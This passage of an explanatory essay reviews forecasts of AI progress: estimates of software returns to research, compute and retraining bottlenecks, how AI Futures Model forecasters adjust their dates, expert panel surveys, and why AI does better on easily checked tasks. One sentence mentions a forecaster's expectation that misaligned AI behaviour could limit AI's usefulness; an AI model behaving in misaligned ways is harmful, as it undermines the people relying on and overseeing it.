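Daniel Eth and Davidson used this approach in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They compared efficiency gains in several fields with the growth in research inputs and got values between 1 and 4, so they concluded that the loop could overcome diminishing returns. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) used a central value of 1.2, based on computer vision. Ege Erdil and colleagues had found a lower value for computer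 chess. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill found higher values for computer vision and language models, using the number of people publishing in each field to measure research effort.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, brings these estimates together and adds another for the cost of running AI.

| Estimate | Based on | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
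| Eth and Davidson for Forethought | several fields | none given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Tadepalli | mainly the compute needed to run AI | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges include values below it. The result also depends heavily on which measure of efficiency the researcher chooses. Tadepalli divides efficiency growth of 0.92 a year by research growth of 0.86 a year, both on a logarithmic scale, to get an r of 1.07. The 0.92 combines four estimates. One, based on the fall in compute needed to reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, is 1.17 and would give an r of about 1.4 by itself. Another,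 which counts only improvements that help equally at every scale of training, is 0.09 and would give an r of about 0.1.

Chan and colleagues show how fast progress could be if the higher estimates are right. They average Ho and Whitfill's results for three fields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling would take 76% as long as the last, and after about a year and a half progress would be ten times as fast as it is today.

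The λ of 1.40 in this example is odd because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, whereas λ is supposed to capture the losses from duplicated work. Tadepalli's model doesn't allow values above 1. If λ is lowered to 1 and r stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17. So r determines whether progress accelerates, but how quickly it accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β.

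Chan and colleagues also list reasons why r could be too high or too low. Computing power grew rapidly during the years behind the estimates, and some gains credited to better software may have needed the extra computing power, which would make r too high. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make r too low. Economists have tested the equation on technologies that improve by a few percent a year, not on a sudden thousandfold increase in researchers. With λ at 0.6, that increase would speed up progress 63-fold, which is hard to believe without knowing what computing power the researchers would have for their experiments.

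### Scarce compute for experiments

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, and a larger AI workforce does not create more chips. Suppose labour and experiment compute matter equally, as in Cotra's calculation, so that research effort is proportional to the square root of each. If only labour grows with S, the condition for accelerating progress becomes r > 2. None of the central estimates in the table is above 2.

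One reply is that better software also lets the same chips run more experiments. If doubling S doubles the number of experiments, both inputs grow and the condition returns to r > 1. But this requires experiments to stay the same size. If researchers have to test ideas on models close in scale to the best ones, experiments will grow as the models do, which cancels the gain.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well labour can replace compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The data suggest that software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but that labour may replace compute fairly easily if experiments can stay small. Chan and colleagues note that researchers already extrapolate successfully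 from very small experiments, but that such experiments may be of little use for predicting what works at ever larger scales.

Another reply is that a company can use its chips better. Suppose it can run a hundred experiments a week and five of them lead to improvements. An AI with better research taste, meaning better judgment about which experiments to run, might choose a hundred that lead to twenty improvements, making progress four times as fast on the same chips. This is how the AI Futures Model can produce a fast takeoff despite the shortage of compute. The reply is reasonable, but nobody has seen research taste well beyond the best human's, so we don't know how much more there is to gain. The company could also move to research that needs more thought and fewer chips, although this probably means giving up some of the most productive experiments.

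### Weak links

Research consists of many tasks that can't easily replace one another. Brilliant code is of little use to a project that can't interpret its results. The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti call such tasks weak links, and argue that they would hold back growth even if AI became extremely productive at everything else. If AI did 90% of research tasks instantly, all the human researchers could move to the remaining 10%. But if no task could make up for a shortage of another, research would still be at most ten times as fast, however much more AI was added.

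The main reply is that AI will also take over the remaining tasks. Reducing the human share from 10% to 1% raises the maximum speedup from ten times to a hundred. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) show that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI automates new tasks fast enough. Their model also includes hardware research and the wider economy, where higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years.

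In World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the same economists calculate that automating only 13% of tasks would be enough for explosive growth. They explain that this figure, like some of their other most striking results, leaves out weak links, the bottlenecks created by tasks only people can do.

Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon to estimate whether automation is fast enough. He assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. Given the spread of task lengths in METR's suite, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people. That would be fast enough by a wide margin. But METR's tasks are easy to check, and the tasks that limit the speed of research are likely to be harder to check. The calculation would count a short task as automated even if it required judgment AI doesn't have.

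### Retraining takes time

When an AI discovers a better training method, the company has to train a new model to benefit from it, and according to Chan and colleagues the largest training runs can take three months or more. The growth equation omits this delay, so every improvement takes effect immediately. The AI Futures Model also omitted it until August 2026, when Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead began simulating the training of the leading AI model. This change made the predicted takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely.

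Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines this delay in general terms. He calls the time for one trip round the loop the generation time, and proves that AI ability can't reach infinity by a fixed date unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. In an old example by Ray Solomonoff, AI doubles the speed of computers in two years. The AI researchers then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on, and the speed becomes infinite after four years. If no generation can take less than three months, the doublings stop getting shorter once they reach that length.

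But a minimum generation time doesn't limit how much better each new model can be. In the top row of the earlier table, the fourth doubling takes about three months and later ones take less. If each training run took three months, the company would have to combine several improvements in the next model. Four models a year, each eight times as good as the last, would still yield about a 4,000-fold improvement. Ord points out that such growth can be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity. For example, growth could be 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after, and so on.

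Companies can shorten the delay from retraining by training an existing model further, or by using better algorithms to train an equally good model in less time. A company that uses better algorithms to finish early gives up the better model it could have trained in a full-length run. Retraining therefore makes a takeoff of a few weeks hard to believe, but a year is still long enough to train several generations of models.

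Ord thinks a likely path has three phases. Progress accelerates while AI replaces people and the generation time falls. It then settles into fast but steady exponential growth once the generation time can't fall much further. It levels off as AI approaches some limit.

### How far can software improve?

Every estimate of r describes past improvements, but r must eventually fall below 1 because software can get only so much out of a given chip. Some of the limits may be close. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give the example of low-level code that already uses a chip at 50% efficiency, which can improve by a factor of two at most. If training has two parts that cost the same and AI can improve only one of them, the total cost can never fall by more than half. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where testing an improvement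 takes few resources, so they think progress could come in bursts that end when the remaining parts limit further gains.

The evidence on scale is perhaps the strongest reason to expect an early limit. Hans Gundlach and colleagues traced a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, and changes that help mainly at large scale accounted for a factor of about 2,700. Only a factor of about 2.6 was independent of scale. If future improvements also need ever larger training runs, software research on a fixed number of chips could soon stop producing gains. In a partial reply, Cunningham and colleagues argue that researchers had more computing power every year and so looked for methods that would use it. If the number of chips stopped growing, researchers might find other methods, though we can't infer from past data how many exist.

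Training data may be another limit. Chan and colleagues say the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress beyond 2028. AI can generate its own training data in fields where a computer can check the answers. These include much of AI research, but not fields such as biology that need slow experiments.

Davidson and Houlden combine the distance to these limits with r and the initial speed-up from automation. They think there is about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. Those years of progress include gains from both chips and software, but the explosion would have to match them with software alone. If effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, three years of progress is about a 700-fold gain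 and ten years is more than a billionfold. It is much easier to believe that software can still improve 700-fold than that it can improve a billionfold.

### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

The growth equation treats doubling a model's quality as equivalent to doubling the number of copies. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students could replace the researcher who led the development of the first GPT models. He therefore separates efficiency, which is how much work AI gets out of a chip on the tasks it can do, from capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do at all. In his model, an explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, progress still has to wait for people to do the remaining tasks, and if only capability improves, the same chips are spread over more tasks without adding any AI workers.

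His central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, and each has to exceed 1. When he varies the inputs within plausible ranges, both exceed 1 in 49% of cases, but he warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. The model leaves out compute for experiments, and including it would make an explosion less likely. The model also doesn't cover fully automated research, and it counts better-than-human research taste only as extra efficiency. Its more useful result is that efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of cases, so the cost of running AI at a fixed level of performance is better evidence about the loop than new records on hard tasks.

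Ord argues that models in which AI becomes cheaper to run describe an efficiency explosion, and that they may understate how fast AI could improve, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. But he adds that even unlimited efficiency might not produce AI that beats people at everything. Current training works best when a program can grade the answer, and more compute may not help much on other tasks.

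Cunningham and colleagues also think AI could accelerate in narrow skills, including optimising its own algorithms, well before it accelerates in the broad skills that matter for the rest of the economy. That would be enough for AI to keep improving itself, but the result would not yet be superintelligence as the AI Futures Project defines it.

They also estimate how close the loop is to sustaining itself, meaning that progress would keep accelerating without more people or chips. In their data, doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 points to the ECI. If each point makes research about 15% more productive, 4.5 points roughly double research productivity, which is what it takes for the next doubling to come faster. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8 are 16 points apart. Even if AI had raised productivity fourfold over that period, as Anthropic's employees reported, the gain would be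 only 9% per point, below the 15% threshold.

Recent gains may be larger than that average. Anthropic's two employee surveys would imply about 14% per point if the ECI rose at its usual rate, though they probably overstate the recent gains. In a July 2026 note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill called their calibration very loose and wrote that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

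### The spread of takeoff lengths

These disagreements leave a wide range of possible takeoffs. With Lifland's settings, the December 2025 version of the AI Futures Model went from an Automated Coder to ASI in less than a year in 26% of runs and in less than three years in 43%. The rest took longer or never reached ASI. The later change for retraining time should lower the 26% figure somewhat, but Lifland also raised his estimate of how fast research taste improves, which pushes it up.

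Most single figures are given without this range. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models the effects of slowing AI development, assumes 18 months from an Automated Coder to TED-AI at full speed, citing the AI Futures Project. That is a reasonable central case, but it doesn't cover the time from TED-AI to ASI, and the loop could be much faster or slower.

A takeoff of less than a year probably requires a large initial speed-up, research taste that keeps improving beyond the human range, and training runs short enough to fit several generations of models into that time. A takeoff of a decade or more requires both the feedback loop to slow and the supply of chips to grow slowly, since fast chip growth would keep software improving even with r below 1. Takeoffs of one to several years need fewer things to go unusually well or badly.

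If an Automated Coder arrived at the end of 2028, Lifland's December settings would give about a 25% chance of ASI by the end of 2029 and a more than 50% chance of ASI after 2031. Uncertainty about takeoff therefore adds years to the later part of an ASI forecast, but the earliest ASI dates are only slightly later than the earliest dates for the Automated Coder.

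## How do forecasters get from a model's output to their own odds?

The people who built the AI Futures Model each run it with their own inputs, then adjust the resulting distribution by hand to allow for whatever they think the model leaves out or gets wrong. In its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project described how Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead each did this. They used the same model and much the same evidence but arrived at different dates. The AI Futures Project replaced these forecasts with earlier ones on 10 November.

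### Weighting the methods

Each forecaster starts from three distributions for the arrival of an Automated Coder, based on coding uplift, time horizons and revenue, and weights them by how much they trust each method. The combined probability of arrival by any date is the weighted average of the three probabilities. If the probabilities for the end of 2027 are 40% from uplift, 20% from time horizons and 10% from revenue, and uplift gets half the weight and the others a quarter each, the combined probability is 27.5%.

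The forecasters gave uplift the most weight. It had a weight of 49.9% on Kokotajlo's forecast page, as quoted by a reader in the comments on the AI Futures Project's blog. On its own, uplift gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by November 2026, 50% by October 2027 and 90% by May 2031. Because it has half the weight, it puts about 5% of the combined forecast before December 2026 and another 5% after May 2031, whatever the other two methods give. A weighted average of probabilities therefore keeps early and late dates that only one method supports. Averaging the dates themselves would lose them. For example, 2028 from one method and 2036 from another would average to 2032, which neither method predicted.

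Another reader objected that uplift measures how much AI helps engineers, and that even a very large uplift doesn't show AI could do the work without them. Someone replied that AI is taking over coding gradually, so uplift still tracks how close AI is to doing all the work. That is probably right for most of that transition, but it may not hold for the last few tasks, and half of Kokotajlo's forecast depends on them.

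The computer then samples the other inputs from ranges that each forecaster has chosen, so personal judgment affects the result well before the final adjustment. For example, the median estimates of how fast AI's research taste improves, on the model's own scale, were 3 for Kokotajlo, about 2.7 for Halstead and 2.3 for Lifland. Lifland had raised his from 2.1 because of a forthcoming test by P-Zero Research, a new organisation. Kokotajlo did not change his because it was already higher.

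### Adjusting the date of the Automated Coder

Lifland moved the model's dates later, partly to allow for errors he couldn't identify. The project's previous model had given December 2028 for a superhuman coder, a slightly harder milestone, but he had kept his own median at 2030. By August he thought 2030 looked closer to the truth. He made a smaller correction this time because the team had tested the new model more thoroughly.

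This adjustment allows for mistakes nobody has found yet. The August update also fixed two that the team had found. The model had omitted retraining time, and it had treated today's rate of progress as the rate people would achieve without AI, which made the time left until an Automated Coder look too short. Unknown errors probably make the model too fast more often than too slow, because models more often leave out real steps than add imaginary ones, and most omitted steps take time.

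Lifland's other reason was that the model assumes training data improve in step with algorithms. He guessed that modelling data separately would lengthen the forecast a bit, at least in cases where AI-generated data are hard to rely on. This should push back the later dates in the distribution more than the earliest ones, which mostly come from cases where data cause no trouble.

Halstead lowered the model's probabilities from 70% to 60% by January 2030 and from nearly 90% to 80% by January 2035 because he thought they were too confident.

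| Automated Coder arrives | Model | Halstead |
|---|---|---|
| Before January 2030 | 70% | 60% |
| January 2030 to January 2035 | nearly 20% | 20% |
| Later or never | just over 10% | 20% |

In effect, he moved ten percentage points of probability from before 2030 to after 2035 and hardly changed the years between. The earlier period lost a seventh of its probability, while the later one nearly doubled. If he cut the probability of each year before 2030 by the same proportion, a 14% chance for the coming year would become 12%. The same adjustment can therefore seem minor to someone planning for next year and large to someone planning for the 2040s.

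He had reasons to move his forecast both earlier and later. P-Zero's preliminary results suggested that Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans in research taste on easily checked tasks, which made an early Automated Coder more likely. He also expected companies to spend more on data centres than the model assumed, since its input data dated from December. But he thought poor judgment and misaligned behaviour might come to limit AI's usefulness even as its technical skill improved, and he allowed for unknown problems. Both of his published cuts move probability to later dates, so he must have found the reasons for delay stronger.

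### Adjusting the takeoff

The model's largest known omission for takeoff is that AI can't speed up the design and production of chips. This makes the modeled takeoff too slow, because hardware arrives at the ordinary pace even when a run needs more of it. Lifland shortened his own takeoff forecast mainly to account for this and for automation in the wider economy.

Halstead adjusted the model's takeoff lengths, meaning the time between an Automated Coder and TED-AI. For each run, he drew a maximum length at random from four equally likely options: two years, five years, ten years or no maximum. He cut any longer takeoff down to that maximum. He also gave each run a 25% chance of a six-month minimum, because real research has more stages than the model and some of them may be impossible to rush. The table shows his rule applied to an invented set of takeoffs.

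| Length of takeoff | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Under 6 months | 20% | 15% |
| 6 months to 2 years | 30% | 48% |
| Over 2 years, up to 5 | 15% | 20% |
| Over 5 years, up to 10 | 10% | 11% |
| Over 10 years or never | 25% | 6% |

The rule removes three-quarters of the takeoffs longer than ten years and only a quarter of those shorter than six months. It barely affects the earliest dates for TED-AI, since the minimum delays a quarter of the fastest runs by less than half a year. Halstead wrote that accounting for hardware automation would make takeoffs of five years or more "quite unlikely", but his rule only halves the share above five years, apparently because he allowed for being wrong about hardware.

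He then reweighted the runs to match his adjusted dates for the Automated Coder. On average, this cut the weight of runs that reached an Automated Coder before 2030 by one-seventh and almost doubled the weight of runs that reached one after 2035. As a result, the long tail of his TED-AI forecast comes more from the chance of a late Automated Coder and less from the chance of a slow takeoff.

Kokotajlo stayed closest to the model on the Automated Coder, moving its date one month earlier and slightly narrowing the distribution. He also shortened the takeoff. According to the reader who quoted his weights, he gave TED-AI a 23% chance by the end of 2027, with a median of November 2028. His adjusted median for a Superhuman AI Researcher was a month later, in December 2028, although TED-AI, which matches top experts at virtually everything, should already be able to do AI research. Adjusting each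 milestone separately can produce contradictions like this. This one is harmless, but it is a reason not to take the months in these forecasts literally.

### Does agreement between the methods justify more confidence?

Kokotajlo narrowed his distribution because all three methods gave nearly the same date for an Automated Coder. He had guessed the inputs without working out what dates they implied, so he took the match as some reason to be more confident. He also found support in a comparison with *AI 2027*. If progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% it would arrive in early 2028.

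Agreement between methods is only informative if they could have gone wrong in different ways. Suppose each method's date is typically off by two years. If the errors are independent, the average of three dates is typically off by about 1.2 years. If they have a correlation of 0.8, the average is typically off by about 1.9 years, so the two extra methods barely improve the estimate.

The errors here are probably closely related. All three methods feed into the same model, so they share its assumptions about chips and the research workforce. If chip supply grows more slowly than expected, all three dates move later. The uplift and revenue estimates also both rely on figures from Anthropic. Kokotajlo, who already had a view about the date, chose the inputs for every method. Some of those inputs, such as the revenue that would indicate an Automated Coder, are based on little data.

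The project's forecasters admitted in a footnote that they might have subconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their views. They tried not to look at the results beforehand, but Lifland saw the simple uplift model's results before setting his uplift inputs. The comparison with *AI 2027* is not very independent either, because Kokotajlo was the scenario's lead author.

The agreement is still some evidence, because task lengths, employees' reports and sales are different kinds of data. If revenue had pointed to 2040, Kokotajlo would have had good reason to widen his forecast. But the weighted average already accounts for this, since the combined distribution is about as wide as the separate ones when their medians coincide and wider when they differ. Making it narrower than the separate distributions is justified only if the methods' errors are independent, and they mostly aren't. Kokotajlo's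 adjustment was slight, so it can't have done much harm, but leaving the width alone would have been easier to defend.

A better test is whether other people reach the same dates from the same evidence, and Kokotajlo and Lifland reach different ones. One reader of the update wrote that if the two couldn't persuade each other, studying their work was unlikely to change the reader's own view much.

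### What panels expect

Panels of forecasters give much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on the eighth wave of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), surveyed in April and May 2026. The panel includes experts, such as AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, along with members of the public and superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate forecasts on other subjects.

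The institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. It then asked which year this would happen, if it did. To qualify as AGI, a commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each one. It must also cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

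The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. The median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. These years assume that AGI arrives before 2100, so someone with the median expert's views would give it only a 20% chance of arriving by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25), 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. Their overall median would be in the late 2050s.

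The wording probably makes the dates later still. A respondent who expects AGI in 2035 but thinks the panel will take five years to agree should answer 2040. A company could also use such a system internally for some time before selling it. The blogger titotal criticised LEAP for asking what its panellists would agree on, and argued in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that respondents had probably misread the long, complicated question. The institute changed its write-up to match what it had asked, but maintained that the problem didn't affect its main findings. It asks the question this way so that it can eventually score the answers. titotal recommended asking directly about progress and keeping separate questions for scoring.

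Another answer from the same survey suggests that wording isn't the whole explanation. The institute asked about METR's 80% time horizon, which was 1.5 hours when the survey began. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but METR measured just over three hours before the survey closed. The expert forecast implies a doubling about every seven months, which is METR's long-run rate and much slower than the recent one. The median expert also gave a 50% chance that the horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. Even at seven months per doubling, it would get there in the autumn of 2027. So the experts expected growth to slow well below its historical rate, while in the models described above, it continues or speeds up.

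Panel members have slowly raised their expectations. LEAP asks them to rate AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among people who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. In the later survey, experts gave level 9 or 10 an average chance of 35%, above the 20% implied for AGI by 2039. Some of them apparently expect AI to transform society before it meets LEAP's definition of AGI, or before the panel agrees that it has.

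Crowd forecasts fall in between. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, reports that the median AGI date on the forecasting site Metaculus moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. The review notes that the site's criteria are easier to meet than those in many other definitions of AGI.

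| Forecaster | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | TED-AI, if nobody deliberately slows down | November 2028 |
| Metaculus users, early 2026 | AGI by the site's criteria | about 2033 |
| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees AGI exists, if this happens before 2100 | 2047 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Same as above | 2050 |

### A forecast of faster progress

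In a pilot study, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters about the speed of AI progress instead of an arrival date. They asked for the probability that effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 through 2023. The median was 20% for the experts and 8% for the superforecasters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) cites these figures as evidence that experts disagree about how much automated research will accelerate AI.

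The two groups' forecasts were much closer when they assumed that AI would outperform human researchers on open-ended, month-long research projects. The experts' median was then 20.5% and the superforecasters' 18%. A superforecaster who held both of that group's median views must have given the assumption less than a 45% chance, because 45% of 18% is already slightly more than 8%. An expert who held both of the experts' median views must have thought either that the assumption was almost certain to come true or that it made little difference. So the groups mostly disagreed about whether AI would become that capable in time.

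The experts in the study thought a threefold acceleration would be more likely than not if a panel of experts concluded that AI could replace human researchers. Some superforecasters were much more sceptical. The two groups also disagreed strongly about whether a threefold acceleration would have extreme effects on society.

Chan and colleagues tentatively extrapolate from recent trends that AI will automate months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. If so, the superforecasters' higher figure applies, although only half a year would then remain before the question's deadline. The figures are fragile because the median of eight experts' answers lies between the fourth and fifth, so one person's change of mind can shift it. METR also warned that participants differed by several orders of magnitude on some questions.

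### Why modellers and panels disagree

Kokotajlo's median and the superforecasters' are nearly two decades apart, partly because the forecasts cover different events under different conditions. Unlike the AI Futures Project, panel members have to allow for regulation, commercial release and cost. But these differences can't plausibly explain the whole gap. The time-horizon answers show that panel members also expect slower technical progress, and the pilot study suggests that superforecasters are less convinced that automated research would be self-reinforcing.

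Selection also matters, because people who expect AI to transform the world soon have more reason to spend years modelling it, while a panel includes people who rarely think about the question. It isn't clear whose judgment deserves more weight. Sarma and colleagues point out that AI researchers know the field but may forecast poorly, that superforecasters forecast well but may not know the field, and that no data show which kind of expertise matters more here. Short-range forecasts haven't resolved this either, since Epoch AI found no significant difference in accuracy between people with early and late timelines (*How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*).

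Agreement within a panel needs the same caution as agreement between Kokotajlo's methods. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes groups that gave similar numbers for very different reasons. Some forecasters attributed high company valuations and the rush to build data centres to a bubble, while others expected AI agents to raise revenue greatly without more staff. These forecasters will react to the same news in opposite ways, so a panel's median can be stable even when its members' forecasts are about to diverge.

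### What the field lacks

Sarma and colleagues found that no outsiders had systematically checked the most influential models by reproducing their results, looking for coding errors or testing other assumptions. Without such checks, Lifland makes his own allowance for unknown mistakes. Outside checks could replace part of that allowance with a list of actual errors and their effects on the forecast dates.

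The review also found too few models. Most quantitative forecasts are based on a few frameworks, written by people who share social circles and incentives, so their errors are likely to be correlated. Sarma and colleagues therefore want competing models with different structures. Yet they also treat the move towards earlier dates across surveys, markets and models as a stronger signal because the methods are independent. That claim has the same weakness as Kokotajlo's, because survey respondents and Metaculus users can read the modellers' forecasts and METR's charts, and may move their dates because the modellers did.

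The review proposes frequent tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away to find out who forecasts AI well. Organisers could then give more weight to people with good scores. This would help most with near-term forecasts, because the results would arrive soon enough to use. According to the review, how to turn these scores into weights for forecasts decades ahead is still an open problem.

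## Why is AI so much better at tasks that are easy to check?

Most measurements behind these forecasts come from tasks that a program can score. AI is unusually good at these tasks and much weaker at work that needs judgment, such as designing AI evaluations. Whether its judgment will soon catch up depends on why it lags.

In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* ("SWE" means software engineering), published in April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research argues that easy checking helps AI in two ways. Companies can train a model on easy-to-check tasks with automatic rewards, and the model can later repeatedly check and correct its own work on a new task. He admits that his earlier forecasts didn't properly account for this double benefit.

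### Automatic rewards in training

Reinforcement learning needs many scored attempts, and software can score them automatically. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, which describes a test where AI rebuilds existing programs, points out that many small checks of a program's behaviour provide a dense reward. If whole programs were scored only as pass or fail, almost every early attempt would fail and the model would have little to learn from. With 2,000 separate checks, an attempt that passes 1,100 can get a higher reward than one that passes 900, even though neither program works yet.

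Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Choosing a research direction is one example. A company might wait two years to find out whether a direction worked, and that single result could reflect luck as much as judgment.

Greenblatt suggests that taste and judgment therefore improve mostly through pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. He guesses that pretraining advances two to three times more slowly than AI as a whole. He also thinks that taste acquired in one field doesn't currently carry over well to others, so a model that judges code well may still judge experiments poorly.

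### Checking while working

Suppose an AI has to write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a chip can run. It starts by writing a few hundred short C programs and working out what each should print, perhaps by running them through an existing compiler. Then it writes a first version of its own compiler, which fails on most of them. It uses the failures to locate faults. If every program that divides negative numbers prints the wrong answer, the fault is probably in the code for division. The AI changes that code and runs all the programs again to check that the fault is fixed and that nothing else broke. Once nearly all of them pass, it adds harder programs and repeats the process.

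Working this way greatly improves the odds of success. Say the compiler has 200 parts and the AI gets each one right 90% of the time. If it can't check anything, the chance that all 200 are right is 0.9^200, which is less than one in a billion. If it can test each part and make up to five attempts at each, the chance is 99.8%, even though the AI is no more skilled.

Real tests are less reliable than this. If they miss one error in twenty, the finished compiler will have about one hidden error on average and a one-in-three chance of having none. Greenblatt suggests having several AIs write tests separately, or having the AI keep improving its tests as it works.

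The example also assumes that every attempt has the same good chance of success. If one part needs an idea that the AI has a 1% chance of finding, five attempts raise that chance to only about 5%, so the project will probably fail.

By early March 2026, Claude had written a C compiler almost entirely by itself. Cotra lists it, along with a web browser and a port of a very large game, as a project that would take people many weeks or months. She says the results weren't perfect but were better than most people expected. A compiler is close to an ideal example of a task that is easy to check, because existing compilers provide the right answers and there is plenty of C code to test it on.

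Cotra also suggests that a project's length may matter less than we'd expect, because longer projects are easier to divide. Several people can't usefully share a one-hour debugging job, where each step depends on the one before, but they can split up a month-long project much more easily, and almost any project that takes years consists of smaller pieces. An AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might then make progress on projects of any size, with some copies managing and others doing the pieces. She doubts that this would work completely, since dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself take two months. Tests probably help here too, because they can show that two pieces don't fit together even when neither AI understands the other's piece.

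### Three kinds of task, and the need for ideas

Greenblatt sorts tasks into three classes according to who can check the result and when. The examples in the table are illustrations.

| Class | Automatic reward in training? | Can the AI check its own work? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easily checked | Yes | Yes | Write a compiler that passes a set of tests |
| Checkable in training only | Yes | Not easily | Predict the result of an experiment, when the company has already run it |
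| Hard to check | Not readily | Not easily | Decide which research direction to pursue |

He thinks AI's performance drops much more from the top row to the middle row than from the middle row to the bottom. If so, AI is better at easily checked tasks mostly because it can correct itself while working, and automatic rewards alone help much less.

Tasks also differ in how much they depend on new ideas, by which he means ideas that aren't already on the internet. Much software work is a long list of tasks that an AI can do one at a time. Software that relies on clever algorithms, or that runs on many machines at once, is harder to build in small steps because a bad design may pass the early tests and then have to be thrown away.

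### How large is the gap?

Greenblatt estimated that AI's 50% time horizon on easily checked software tasks that need few new ideas was around 20 times its horizon on METR's suite. He had expected a factor of about 4, and he considered a factor well above 100 plausible. METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours at the time, so a factor of 20 gives 240 hours, or six working weeks, and a factor of 100 gives about seven months. His own range for publicly available models on 1 March was a month to several years, assuming that the AI could spend about as much as a human would cost.

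The estimate is a judgment based on a few demonstrations, including the C compiler and Greenblatt's own trials. In these trials, he wrote software that coordinates several AI agents and used it on two projects that he thought would take 3 to 30 person-years. He spent an hour or two writing guidance, much of which he reused for other tasks, and sometimes had to tell the AI to keep going or clean up its code.

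In each project, the AI did what looked to Greenblatt like 3 to 12 months of useful work. That is between about 1% and a third of a project that takes 3 to 30 years, so the AI made a lot of progress without finishing either one. One result came close to beating a large closed-source program in some respects, but had bugs and lacked some features. The other was impressive but mostly worse than the best open-source equivalent. Code quality was low in both, though he later found methods he thought would have made it mostly acceptable. Greenblatt didn't name the projects, so others can't check his assessment of the work.

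His most informative comparison is with a third task, which was also easy to check but needed better ideas. The task, taken from AI research, was to improve something that experts had already optimised heavily. The AI made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress, at most a tenth of what it made on the software projects. It spent most of its time on small adjustments and was poor at finding ideas and choosing which to investigate. Easy checking alone therefore wasn't enough to produce months of progress. The AI may also have made less progress partly because there was little improvement left to find.

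The long horizons also apply only at 50% reliability. Greenblatt expected the horizon at 90% to be far shorter, closer to hours or days than to months even at the end of 2026. As on METR's suite, the 50% figure mostly reflects differences between tasks. In the compiler example, a project fails if even one of its 200 parts needs an idea the AI can't find. To succeed on 90% of projects, an AI must be able to handle almost every such obstacle, and longer projects are likely to contain more of them.

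### What later tests found

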